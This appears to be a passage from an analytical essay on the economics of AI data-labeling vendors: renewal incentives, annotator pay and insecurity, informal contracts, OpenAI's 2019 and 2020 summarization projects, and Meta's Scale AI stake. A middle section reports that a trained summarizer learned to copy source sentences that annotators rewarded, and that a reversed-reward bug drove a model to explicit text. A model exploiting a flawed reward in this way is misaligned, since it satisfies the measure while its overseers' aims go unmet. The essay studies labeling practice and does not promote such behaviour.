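A chance of renewal changes the result. Assume each contract has six batches and that, if both sides have kept their promises, the lab renews with probability p each time. Ignoring interest, the gains at stake in the last batch are:

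6 × S × p/(1 − p)

| Chance of renewal | At stake in the last batch | Enough for c = $40,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $15,000 | No |
| 40% | $40,000 | Only just |
| 60% | $90,000 | Yes |

The vendor has more at stake in earlier batches, because the rest of the current contract also depends on them. So if it labels the last batch faithfully, it will label the earlier ones faithfully too. Below 40 percent, faithful labeling fails in the last batch and then in each batch before it.

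A lab should therefore wait to decide on renewal until it has examined the final batch, and should tell the vendor this in advance. If a lab announces in week four that it won't renew, it loses its influence over the last two weeks. A lab that has already decided to leave has reason to keep quiet about it. Vendors presumably know this, so they will discount vague talk of a long partnership. Lambert advises labs to treat buying data from vendors as an ongoing process of working toward a goal. Buying this way also gives vendors the most reason to care about the last batch.

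### A lasting contract staffed by casual workers

The lab deals with the vendor, and the vendor deals separately with each annotator. The prospect of future work can influence how an annotator labels only if the condition holds in both relationships.

An annotator paid $1 a comparison loses about $20 an hour by reading carefully instead of skimming, as in the earlier example of piece rates. Over a 30-hour week, that is $600. Suppose a week of careful work leaves the annotator and vendor together $300 better off than their alternatives would. If work continues from one week to the next with probability 0.9, their expected future gains are $2,700, more than enough to support careful reading. At a probability of 0.6, the gains are only $450, less than the $600 lost. The work must be at least two-thirds likely to continue for future gains to cover that loss.

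A vendor could expect years of business from a lab while its annotators expect the work to end within days. If the lab paid the vendor a $30,000 bonus for good labels, annotators who never heard about it would keep skimming the material they label.

A strong relationship with the lab gives the vendor a reason to strengthen its relationship with annotators. The vendor could spend part of the $40,000 on higher hourly pay or on keeping good annotators between projects. If the lab's future orders are uncertain, though, that spending looks wasteful. A lab can also work with annotators directly and keep the same people for a long time, as OpenAI did in some of its research.

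### Cancellations, layoffs and a liquidation

The risk of losing work gives annotators a reason to be careful only if being careful reduces that risk. Suppose continued work is worth $3,000 to an annotator. If careless annotators have a 25 percent chance of losing their place each week and careful ones have none, careful reading is worth $750 a week, more than the $600 it costs. If projects end so often for other reasons that careful annotators also have a 20 percent chance of losing their place, careful reading is worth only $150. Careless annotators face the same 25 percent risk in both cases, but in the second it has little effect on how people read.

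The most detailed recent account is closer to the second case. Katya, the pseudonymous writer who worked for Mercor, told 科技迷M that her first project stopped without warning two days after she started. A few days later, a supervisor announced it was canceled. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment and thought she could plan around the job.

Mercor offered her other work within days, so her relationship with the vendor outlasted the project. But two days would have given Mercor little evidence of how well she worked. The new offer came on a Sunday evening, with a video briefing scheduled for 45 minutes after she signed. Because the first job had vanished, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Insecurity made her work long hours, but long hours don't ensure careful reading and may well make it harder.

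Mercor has said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its chief executive has said that its network has more than five million people. If the two figures are comparable, fewer than 1 percent of its experts work in a given week. A pool that large makes any one annotator easy to replace and gives those not working little reason to expect work.

Some dismissals depend on conduct. Contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for secretly using AI, which should discourage others who think they would be caught. The suspensions in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey are harder to interpret, because few of the workers thought their employer's standards were completely clear, and people who don't know what would get them suspended can't easily avoid it by doing better work.

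There is less evidence on the relationship between labs and vendors, because they seldom publish their contracts or renewal decisions. Mercor's rapid growth suggests plenty of repeat business, although a company's revenue can grow while individual projects keep ending. Google's decision to drop Appen shows that a vendor can lose even a very large account.

Vendors may go out of business. In *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, Perrigo (2026) reported in November that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, based on a letter to its creditors. Sama blamed lawsuits, and nothing in the report suggests that its labels got worse. In the model, however, a vendor whose managers privately expect it to close has a δ near zero, and its customers may not know this until the vendor announces the closure.

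A vendor can also stay in business but lose the employees who understood the client. In December 2026, Scale AI confirmed cuts to the team that works with leading labs, including OpenAI and Google. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, cites a person familiar with the matter who estimated that dozens of jobs were cut. The company said it was still investing in this business and was restructuring the team to serve customers better. The cuts don't show that any lab ended a contract. But unwritten promises depend on people remembering them, and a new account manager may not know that the previous one always redid poor batches for free.

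### Believing a promise and understanding it

In the model, both sides are assumed to recognize faithful work. Gibbons and Henderson think this assumption is often wrong. They distinguish credibility, which is whether the other side believes a promise, from clarity, which is whether it understands the promise in the same way. The prospect of future business can make a promise credible, but the two sides may still understand it differently.

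One of their examples is the bank Credit Suisse, which took control of the investment bank First Boston. For two years the whole industry did poorly, and First Boston's bankers received bonuses that were low but similar to those elsewhere. In the third year First Boston did better than before but worse than its rivals. Credit Suisse raised the bonuses, though not to the rivals' level, and many prominent bankers left. The Swiss owners thought the rule had always been to pay for performance, while the bankers thought it was to match the market. Until that year, both rules had led to the same bonuses.

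A lab and vendor could interpret "We'll renew if the labels are good" differently. The vendor may take "good" to mean high scores on golden questions and high agreement among annotators, while the lab may mean that the labels improve its model. During the first two contracts, the scores, agreement and model might all improve. During the third, the scores and agreement might stay high while the model stops improving, perhaps because the annotators share a misreading of the guidelines. If the lab then goes elsewhere, the vendor will think the lab broke its promise.

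Even a long relationship can leave the terms of an informal promise unsettled. The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric paid its workers by the piece and added a discretionary bonus for things like dependability and cooperation. For decades the average bonus was about as large as the piece-rate pay. Then the company expanded abroad and lost so much money there that it made a loss overall, while its Cleveland plant earned record profits. Nobody had needed to decide before whether the bonus depended on Cleveland's profits or the whole company's. Lincoln based it on Cleveland's and borrowed money to pay it.

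Each party also needs to know what the other could do and how it would respond. Gibbons and Henderson give the example of the cord that workers on Toyota's assembly lines pull when they see a problem. If a supervisor can't fix the problem quickly, the line may stop, which is very expensive. Workers and supervisors have to learn which problems justify pulling the cord and what happens to someone who pulls it by mistake. A worker who expects punishment won't pull it. Annotators face much the same choice when they notice an unclear clause, and a vendor that promises to welcome questions may need to answer several trivial ones politely before annotators believe the promise.

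Clarity and credibility affect each other, because a misunderstanding can look like cheating. If a batch strongly favors long answers, the lab may not know whether the annotators misread the guideline or just skimmed. Suppose the lab ends the relationship in either case, and any batch has a 10 percent chance of an honest misreading. The effective δ falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the upper limit on c falls from $90,000 to about $43,000. With a 12 percent chance, the limit is about $38,000, so the vendor no longer has enough reason to do faithful work that costs $40,000. A lab can prevent some of this loss by investigating before it punishes anyone, but it shouldn't forgive every bad batch, or the vendor will call all of them misunderstandings.

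Gibbons recalls the economist Oliver Williamson describing relational contracts in conversation as "deals that start when you sign them". This is almost literally true of labeling, since labs and vendors agree on the instructions after they sign. They may also be unable to discuss some cases usefully until they have encountered them. Gibbons and Henderson mention a model by Glenn Ellison and Richard Holden that makes this assumption. In the model, the order of early cases affects how useful a manager's later instructions can be. A vendor whose first batch happened to include several ibuprofen pairs might learn more about what a lab wants than one that started with easy questions.

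### An experiment on rules and principles

In *Building an Equilibrium* (2021), Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues tested whether the wording of an informal agreement helps people adapt to a surprise. They paired 242 participants from a university pool as buyers and sellers. Each pair had 15 minutes to chat and write a short, non-binding agreement. Then, in each round, the seller chose a quality from 0 to 10 while the buyer chose a price. Everyone knew that the game would change after five rounds, but not how.

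At first, top quality was worth 100 points to the buyer and cost the seller 40, so a price of 70 left each with 30. After the change, the same quality was worth 200 points. If the price stayed at 70, the buyer would now get 130 and the seller still 30. In some rounds the buyer could also make a very good purchase elsewhere, which would leave the seller with the production cost and no payment. The second part had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, which corresponds to a δ of 0.9.

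The researchers distinguished rules, which stated a quality and a price in numbers, from principles, which gave general guidance. "Quality 10 for 70 points" would be a rule, and "we always split the profit equally" would be a principle. Of the 60 pairs who received no special advice, 30 percent agreed on a principle, usually with a rule as an example. Before the change, these pairs did about as well as pairs that had only a rule. After the change, they earned an average of 1,752 points, compared with 1,348 for the rule-only pairs.

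Having a principle seems to have gone with a greater willingness to keep to the agreement, more than with a clearer idea of its meaning. This reason differs slightly from the one the theory of clarity suggests. Before the second part, participants said what their agreement required in several possible new situations, and what they would actually do. Pairs with principles weren't significantly more likely to agree about what it required, but they were much more likely to have both partners do what each thought it required.

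That could be because cooperative people like principles. To test whether principles cause better results, the researchers gave another 61 randomly chosen pairs a note suggesting they think about general principles for the unknown second part. The share of pairs with a principle rose from 30 to 85 percent, but average earnings hardly changed.

The note helped more pairs settle on top quality right after the change, but it didn't help them agree on what the buyer should pay. Both partners benefit from making their total gain as large as possible, but they have opposite interests in how to divide it. Among the pairs in this group that started the second part at top quality, average quality was 9.4 when the buyer paid at least what the seller expected and 6.6 when the buyer paid less.

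For a lab, this suggests that telling a vendor to "judge as a careful pharmacist would" may improve the labels but still leave a dispute over who pays for the pharmacist's extra time. A fixed hourly rate for new work, which Hart and Moore's theory favors, would address that dispute, which the principles in the experiment failed to settle. The experiment had no intermediary vendor and no formal contract, and its participants had known each other for only minutes. The failure of the added note may be its most useful result for labs, because adding a page of values to a contract is a similar intervention.

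### What other labs can find out

Even if a lab will never return, a vendor may still do the last batch well because other labs might hear about poor work. Suppose skimping would save the vendor $40,000, but there is a 30 percent chance that other labs would find out, which would cost it $150,000 in profits from other customers. The expected loss is $45,000, which is more than the vendor would save.

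Some vendors delivered only under legal or financial threat, so reputation hasn't always been enough to secure even the most basic promises. Lambert calls this a recurring pattern but doesn't name the vendors or say how many there were. Such a threat would help a lab much less if the data arrived on time but was full of careless labels, and a lab that makes one may not be able to count on favors from the vendor afterwards.

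The seller's market probably explains some of this. A vendor with a queue of customers loses little by angering one, because it can find a replacement within weeks. Labs also compete with each other and keep their training methods secret, which gives them reason not to share what they know about vendors. According to Lambert, some vendors have even listed companies they never worked with as customers, and when challenged said they "didn't know how that happened".

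Personal networks may partly make up for this. Lambert says that access to vendors depends on who you know. Gibbons and Henderson cite research on alliances between biotechnology firms, which found that partners closer together in the industry's network relied less on owning shares in each other and paid more up front. That fits the idea that people behave better when their other partners will hear how they behaved. If so, a new lab with no connections would be worst placed to get fast delivery or honest work.

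Greene (2021), in *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation*, proposed a more public solution. Greene, who worked at Adobe, worried about a "race to the bottom" in which customers compare vendors mainly on price and speed, and vendors can't charge for quality that buyers don't see. Competition on price also weakens reputation as an incentive, because a vendor that makes no profit on future orders loses nothing when those orders go elsewhere.

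The proposal is a voluntary scorecard with 15 areas, each graded excellent, good, poor or unacceptable. One unacceptable grade usually disqualifies a vendor. The project team can show the scores to its purchasing department to explain why it didn't choose the lowest bid. Several of the areas concern how a vendor deals with an incomplete guideline:

| Area | A practice that scores well | A practice that scores badly |
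|---|---|---|
| Annotators' questions | Annotators ask and clients answer inside the labeling tool, and the time is paid | Annotators have no way to ask |
| Changes to instructions | Every version has a number | The vendor makes changes on its own |
| Testing the guideline | A small group tries it first | The vendor insists that it cover every eventuality |
| Pay | A full-time salary with benefits | A rate per label that comes to less than a living wage |
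| Delivery | Each label comes with the annotator's ID, the time spent and the guideline version | The client gets only the merged result |

Most of these practices are easier to verify than good judgment. A lab could check them before signing a contract and write some of them into it. Other labs could check them too, without seeing anyone's confidential data. The scorecard could therefore help courts enforce contracts and help vendors build reputations.

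Greene doesn't test whether vendors with high scores produce better labels. A vendor could improve its score by adding a question box to its software, even if it answered the questions badly. This kind of scorecard also can't show whether a vendor's annotators understand a particular lab's guideline, which they can learn only by working with it.

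## What closer contact with annotators changed in two OpenAI projects

In two projects, published in 2019 and 2020, OpenAI researchers used annotators' choices to train models to summarize text. In the 2019 project, the researchers wrote instructions and left Scale AI to manage the annotators. In the 2020 project, they trained the annotators themselves and stayed in touch with them throughout, and the annotators' choices matched the researchers' much more often. Much else changed between the two projects, so closer contact probably explains only part of the improvement. The models are primitive by today's standards, but labs seldom describe their dealings with annotators in this much detail.

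### Sixty thousand labels through Scale AI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, with up to 60,000 labels for each. For every label, an annotator read a text and picked the best of four summaries. Under the written instructions, which were only a few lines long, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one contained information that wasn't in the text. The researchers added about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves.

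Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted annotators. It used the questions on which several of them agreed as golden questions to test a larger group of freelancers, and removed those who did badly. This check weakened as training changed the model's style, because the golden questions used summaries from the original model and so looked less like the real work. The researchers also fed labels into training continuously, so the reward model could learn from a careless annotator's labels before Scale caught the annotator.

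The trained model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles. However, they preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the model's summaries.

### Two explanations for the copying

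Ziegler and colleagues suggest, first, that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones were accurate. A model trained only on human-written summaries paraphrased more, and only 8 of its Reddit summaries and 19 of its news summaries were accurate. The fault lay in the lack of a clause about copying, since an annotator who chose a copied sentence over an inaccurate paraphrase was following the instructions.

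This doesn't explain why human-written summaries lost so heavily. The researchers therefore suspected that some annotators weren't judging the quality the researchers had in mind. Anyone can quickly see whether a summary repeats sentences from a post, but checking a paraphrase requires reading the post closely. Annotators who looked mainly for copying could work faster. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of shortcut when a buyer can measure how much workers produce but not how carefully they work.

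The 2020 project casts doubt on this explanation, at least for news. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that annotators they had trained also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. In 20 of the 143 comparisons the researchers examined, annotators had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. The human summary left out a key point in 13 of those 20 and contained information missing from the article in 10. The human summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the annotators had judged reasonably.

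The shortcut explanation fits the Reddit posts better. Scale's annotators preferred a post's first three sentences to the human summary 97 percent of the time, while simple copied summaries did poorly with the 2020 annotators. But the 2020 project had also removed very short human summaries, which were usually bad, so annotators were more likely to prefer the ones that remained.

A software bug revealed another problem with keeping annotators at a distance. In a separate task, the 2019 researchers were training a model to continue stories cheerfully, and had told annotators to rate sexually explicit text very low. The bug reversed the reward, and the model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later wrote that something like the cord Toyota's workers can pull to stop the assembly line would have let any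 annotator stop the run.

### How the 2020 project trained its annotators

Stiennon and colleagues began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few annotators to do the same and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. They recruited that group through the freelance site Upwork and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. The vendors still supplied annotators, but the researchers now dealt with those annotators directly.

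New annotators went through paid training. On some practice items, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough. They later fired the weakest annotators and kept good ones for the whole project. They paid by the hour rather than per comparison. They also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls.

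The written guideline listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of a post to matching its style. According to the guideline, there were no firm rules for weighing these qualities against each other, and annotators would learn how to do so through practice and feedback. A medical guideline could likewise leave open how to treat a missing warning, and a researcher in the chat room could explain the first few cases.

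Most batches also included a check on whether annotators' standards were shifting. The researchers repeated one type of comparison, between human summaries and those of an early model, and tracked how often annotators preferred each, which stayed roughly constant. Such a check can reveal a gradual change in judgment that annotators make together, which wouldn't show up in measures of how often they agree with each other.

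### Agreement, corrected for chance

The agreement rates from the two projects aren't directly comparable. Two people choosing at random among four summaries will agree 25 percent of the time, and two people choosing between two summaries will agree 50 percent of the time. A common correction measures how far agreement has moved from chance toward perfection:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

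The 2019 paper is inconsistent about how often researchers and annotators agreed. Its main text gives 38 percent for cheerful stories and 46 percent for Reddit summaries. A table in its appendix gives 44 and 38 percent, respectively, and lists the main text's figures as the rates of agreement between pairs of annotators. The table below includes both figures for Reddit summaries.

| Who is compared | Observed | Chance | Corrected |
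|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: two researchers | 61% | 25% | 48% |
| 2019: researcher and annotator | 46% or 38% | 25% | 28% or 17% |
| 2020: two researchers | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| 2020: researcher and annotator | 77% | 50% | 54% |

Researchers agreed with each other about equally often in both projects. Annotators agreed with researchers much less often than that in 2019 and about as often in 2020. The annotators' rate was slightly higher in 2020, but the difference is within the margin of error. The 77 percent agreement rate also comes from one set of pairs that the researchers had labeled heavily. For all the labels used to train the reward model, the researchers estimated 73 percent agreement, or 46 percent after correction.

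The correction assumes that people either agree for a good reason or choose evenly at random among all the options. This can be badly wrong. Suppose two judges see two good summaries and two poor ones, and both prefer the good ones but have no preference within each kind. Asked for the best of the four, they agree 50 percent of the time, which the formula corrects to 33 percent. If they instead compare the same summaries two at a time, they agree on 83 percent of the pairs, which it corrects to 67 percent, double the earlier figure even though their opinions are the same.

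The 2020 figures also leave out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, while the 2019 annotators had to choose something, so comparing annotators with researchers within each project is safer. In 2019, annotators' corrected agreement with researchers was between a third and three-fifths of the researchers' agreement with each other. In 2020, it was about equal to the researchers' agreement with each other or higher. This measure also shows a large improvement, but not what caused it.

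### What else changed

The researchers changed nearly everything about how they collected labels, not just how often they spoke to annotators.

| | 2019 project | 2020 project |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Best of four summaries | Better of two, on a nine-point scale |
| Collection | Continuous, during training | Large batches between rounds of training |
| Screening | Golden questions | Speed and agreement with researchers |
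| Software | Scale's system | A website the researchers built |
| Starting model | GPT-2, in the main version | A larger model already trained on human summaries |

Batches alone could have raised quality, because they gave the researchers time to find poor labels before training on them. Ziegler and colleagues had already decided to use batches in future for this reason. The new website may also have helped, because it had annotators write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

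The effect of screening is the hardest to separate from the effect of contact. Suppose half the applicants agree with researchers 65 percent of the time and half agree 80 percent of the time. A lab that keeps only the second group will see average agreement rise from 72.5 to 80 percent, even if nobody learns from the chat room. In 2020 the researchers kept annotators partly because their judgments matched the researchers' own, so some of the 77 percent agreement reflects that selection.

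The decline in copying isn't good evidence that closer contact mattered, either. The larger of the two main 2020 models copied slightly less than a similar model trained only on human summaries, and the smaller one copied slightly more. Neither copied almost everything, as the 2019 model had. But in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues also tried starting from a model trained on human summaries. With annotators from the same vendor, the resulting model copied whole sentences only 6 percent of the time for Reddit posts, instead of 71 percent. The different starting point could account for most of the decline.

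### Why removing weaker annotators didn't help

Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the annotators who agreed least with researchers didn't improve the reward model, although it should have if such agreement is what makes labels useful. Removing labels that annotators had marked as less certain made the reward model worse.

One likely reason is that mediocre labels still contain information. Even the least skilled annotators had about 65 percent agreement on the hardest pairs, which is better than guessing. A reward model can average out scattered mistakes, but not mistakes that many annotators share. The researchers had also already fired the weakest annotators, so the filter had fewer bad labels to remove.

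*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) suggests another reason. Gooding and Mansoor trained a separate reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the 2020 data. The model trained on a range of agreement levels predicted new choices best, ahead of the one trained on the comparisons with the highest agreement. The model trained on the lowest agreement did worst. When nearly everyone agrees, one summary is usually much better than the other, so the reward model learns little about close cases. The study selected comparisons rather than annotators, but an annotator who happens to receive many close pairs will also have a low agreement rate.

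So a lab shouldn't assume that raising agreement by a few points will improve its reward model. Training annotators to apply the lab's priorities to close pairs may help more than removing those who disagree about those pairs, although neither project tested this.

### What discussion can settle

Researchers on the 2020 project agreed on about 65 percent of the hardest pairs and 80 percent of the easiest, but on about 95 percent of the pairs they had discussed. Most of their disagreements were evidently not fixed differences in values. One researcher may have missed something in the post, or the two may have weighed coverage and accuracy differently until they talked. Some researchers may have given in. The 95 percent figure covers only the pairs they discussed, so it doesn't show that they would agree as often on new ones.

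The researchers could treat whatever they agreed on as correct, because their stated aim was summaries that were good "according to our judgments". Annotators who hold the same discussion without the researchers can agree just as firmly on the wrong answer. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a similar result with AI judges. Rewriting the clauses that the judges had applied differently made them agree more with each other about summaries, but did not detectably change their agreement with human experts. The rewriting procedure used no information about which reading of a clause the experts held.

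Agreements reached in discussion are also easy to lose. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters contracted by Salesforce scored five recorded conversations separately, then met with a moderator to settle the unclear cases. They left the written rubric unchanged and kept only informal notes. This may work while the same three people do all the rating, but a fourth rater would have to work through the unclear cases again.

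For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), OpenAI rehired many of the annotators from its 2020 project. A second annotator often gave detailed feedback on the first one's work, and the first could reply. The researchers also filled a gap in the 2020 guideline, under which annotators had tended to favor longer summaries. Length had explained about a third of the larger trained model's advantage over a model that had only imitated human summaries. The new guideline told annotators to treat each summary's length as a budget and ask which summary used its budget better. Wu and colleagues found that length then had no significant effect on ratings, though the change in task from Reddit posts to novels may be part of the reason.

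### Recent evidence on direct contact

Newer projects use many of the same practices but seldom test them. For *SAM 3* (2025), a model that finds objects in images, Meta met its vendor every week, answered questions about unusual cases in a shared spreadsheet and kept adding such cases to the guideline. Meta credits these practices with reducing repeated mistakes. The vendor passed feedback on to individual annotators, so Meta had closer contact with the vendor than with the annotators.

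*The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) reports disagreement between annotators before and after a meeting. Five graduate students divided French citizens' written proposals into separate arguments. A third of the way through, four of them met to discuss difficult cases. Their average disagreement about where to divide the text then fell from 0.10 to 0.08, where 0 is perfect agreement. The researchers credit the meeting, but there was no comparison group, and the students may have improved with practice.

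The IBM project remains the most informative recent comparison of direct and indirect contact, despite the differences in pay and experience. In a later survey, all seven in-house annotators described the steps of the task in the right order. Three of the ten vendor annotators who had each written more than 100 conversations didn't, so practice alone hadn't corrected their misunderstanding. Rosenthal and colleagues also checked whether the in-house reviewers had judged the vendor's work unfairly. Software had flagged a possible fault in 74 percent of the conversations the reviewers rejected, but also in 60 percent of those they accepted, so the check doesn't rule out favoritism.

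Researchers sometimes have good reason to avoid contact with annotators. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) tested a method for making AI judges more consistent. Its researchers wrote the guideline but had no contact with the 46 contractors who followed it. A separate team recruited and managed the contractors and could exclude people only for reasons unrelated to the results, such as failing attention checks. This kept the researchers from influencing the people whose judgments would test their method.

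In OpenAI's 2020 project, by contrast, annotators trained to agree with the researchers also judged the finished models. That suited a project about matching the researchers' idea of a good summary, but people who had never dealt with the researchers might have rated the models lower. Where people disagree about how a model should behave, Stiennon and colleagues thought researchers' labels were probably the wrong standard, and they recommended hiring annotators from the groups the model would affect.

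## When labs bring annotation in-house or buy into a vendor

In its 2020 summarization project, OpenAI trained the annotators and decided which ones to keep, even though vendors had supplied some of them. A lab can go further by employing annotators directly or buying a stake in the vendor. Economists have a theory, based on the gaps in contracts, about when that is worthwhile. Nobody has tested it on labeling. The figures in the calculations below are invented unless a source is named.

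### Who decides when the contract is silent

In 1983, Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman began to ask why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Hart (2016) describes their work on a formal answer in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*. When a contract omits a situation, somebody still has to decide how to use the machines, buildings or software involved. Economists call the right to make that decision a residual control right, and it belongs to whoever owns the asset. Hart compares these rights to any other good, in that it is sometimes more efficient for one owner to hold them all and sometimes for several owners to split them.

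In labeling, both sides have to prepare before they know what the preparation will earn them. A vendor can teach its managers how a lab thinks about medical answers, and the lab's researchers can build worked examples and golden questions into the labeling software. A contract can't easily require either, because a court couldn't tell thorough preparation from a token effort. Afterwards they bargain over the next batch, and each side gets better terms if its preparation would still be useful without the other. The danger of hold-up therefore also affects what both sides do before the bargaining starts.

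Suppose they split the gains from continuing equally, and one side's preparation doesn't improve the other's fallback. Then:

return on preparing = ½ × (value if they continue + value if they part)

Suppose each side's preparation costs $60,000 and adds $100,000 in value if the lab and vendor keep working together. If they part, the side that owns the software and project records can still get $40,000 from its own preparation, and the other side gets nothing.

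| Owner of software and records | Vendor's return | Lab's return | Who prepares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $70,000 | $50,000 | Only the vendor |
| Lab | $50,000 | $70,000 | Only the lab |

Ideally both the lab and the vendor would prepare, but neither form of ownership achieves that, so the owner should be the one whose preparation is worth more. If the lab's examples would add $110,000 and the vendor's training still $100,000, the lab should own the software. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) summarize the general result that ownership should go to the party with the most important investments in the relationship, or to people whose skills are indispensable to it.

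Economists have found problems with this theory. According to an article on VoxEU, Hart largely stopped using it after Maskin and Tirole argued that rational parties can often contract around events they can't describe. His work with Moore on grievances came later. Bengt Holmström objects in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* that the theory explains why a person might own an asset but not why firms own nearly everything their employees work with. He suggests that owning the assets also gives a firm control over the contracts people make about them. In labeling, the company that runs the software can decide who sees which instructions and what the system records. OpenAI seems to have some of this control through Feather, its internal platform, without owning the vendors whose contractors use it.

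### What a lab can own

| Asset | Can the lab own it? | If the lab and vendor part |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling software | Yes, by building or buying it | The owner keeps it |
| Labels, tasks and test items | Yes, by contract | The lab keeps them, but may not be the only one with a copy |
| Rulings on unclear cases | Yes, if somebody wrote them down | The lab keeps whatever reached it |
| Annotators' and managers' judgment | No | They can work for anyone who will hire them |

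*The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991) argues that human capital, meaning people's knowledge and skill, can't be bought or sold, so a firm influences people by controlling the physical assets they need. If a lab buys a vendor for its excellent medical annotators, they may resign the next week, leaving the lab with software and records that are worth less without them.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) points out that an owner can threaten to fire particular workers, while a client can only threaten to stop dealing with the whole firm. If a manager has taught 200 annotators to misread a clause, a lab that owns the operation can replace the manager and keep the annotators. A client can ask the vendor to replace the manager, but if the vendor refuses, the client has to keep the manager or lose all 200 annotators.

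Labs should outsource work that depends on general knowledge, such as checking whether code runs, because the training a vendor gives its annotators is useful to many customers. They should build their own teams when the work depends most on the lab's own view of unclear cases, such as how cautious a chatbot should be about medicine. Buying a vendor makes most sense if the vendor owns software or records that the lab couldn't reproduce, and if few of its other customers would leave after the purchase.

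Bringing annotation in-house or buying into a vendor doesn't fill the gaps in a guideline. An employee judging the ibuprofen pair lacks the same rule as a contractor and still has to interpret what the lab wants. An American employee might also favor the reply with the American hotline. The lab can correct an employee more directly, but only after somebody notices the mistake.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

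In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, and Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), the shares carried no voting rights, and few of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were due to move to Meta.

In the theory's terms, Meta bought hardly any control, because non-voting shares give it no right to decide what Scale does in situations its contracts don't cover. Meta could still have influence as a large customer, and Wang stayed on Scale's board. Fortune (2025) called the deal "the world's most expensive acqui-hire", a purchase made mainly to get people. That fits the point about human capital, since even buying every share in Scale would not have obliged Wang to work for Meta.

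Even without a change of control, Scale's other clients had reason to worry, because their orders could show Meta what they were trying to improve. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at first that the company meant to keep working with Scale. Within days, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI was leaving. A spokesperson said the withdrawal had begun before the deal, Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI needed more expertise than Scale could provide. OpenAI was turning to newer vendors such as Mercor. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Google also planned to leave.

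OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since Forbes had already reported that OpenAI had been winding down the work for months. Its departure is therefore weak evidence that clients leave a vendor when a rival invests in it. A memo from Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, is better evidence. Scale cut about 14 percent of its workforce a month after the deal, and Droege blamed overexpansion and bureaucracy, but he also hoped to "win back customers that have slowed down work with us" (quoted in American Bazaar, 2025). TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* describes the reorganized unit as the one that annotated data for chatbots such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

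Scale has since looked for business elsewhere. In July 2026 it appointed Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, as chief executive. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months. DeSouza told Axios that demand for labeling would keep growing too (*Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO*, 2026). By mid-2026 Scale had about 1,300 full-time staff, according to Faisal, and was aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue that year.

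*알렉산드르 왕 메타행 이후 계속되는 후폭풍…스케일AI, SW 엔지니어 추가 감원* (유진, 2026) connects Scale's December 2026 job cuts to rivals' reduced cooperation since the Meta deal. But the affected team still worked with OpenAI and Google, according to Faisal, so those relationships may have partly survived or resumed.

Meta kept Wang, the person it wanted, and he was its chief AI officer in October 2026. That month, *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) described how a phone call between him and Mark Zuckerberg led to Meta's new AI laboratory. Although Meta owned nearly half of Scale, it also bought from Mercor until a security breach in 2026.

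### Tutors and drafted engineers

xAI recruits people it calls AI tutors to train Grok. Their jobs have included accounting, finance, science and comedy, according to DoNews' *xAI暂停招聘AI导师，Grok专业训练策略调整* (2026), a short item labeled as AI-generated. The theory can explain why a lab would hire comedians directly, because no guideline can define what is funny and the lab's own taste matters a great deal. But xAI hadn't brought all its annotation in-house, since Scale was also annotating data for Grok in 2025.

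xAI had already cut several groups of generalist tutors in favor of specialists when, in early June 2026, it paused hiring. DoNews gives the reason as a personnel department too overloaded to process candidates, four months after xAI merged with SpaceX. Days later, Liang (2026), in *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China*, reported new recruitment, so the pause was either short or partial. Finding and vetting specialists is much of what a vendor sells, and a lab that employs its own has to do this work itself.

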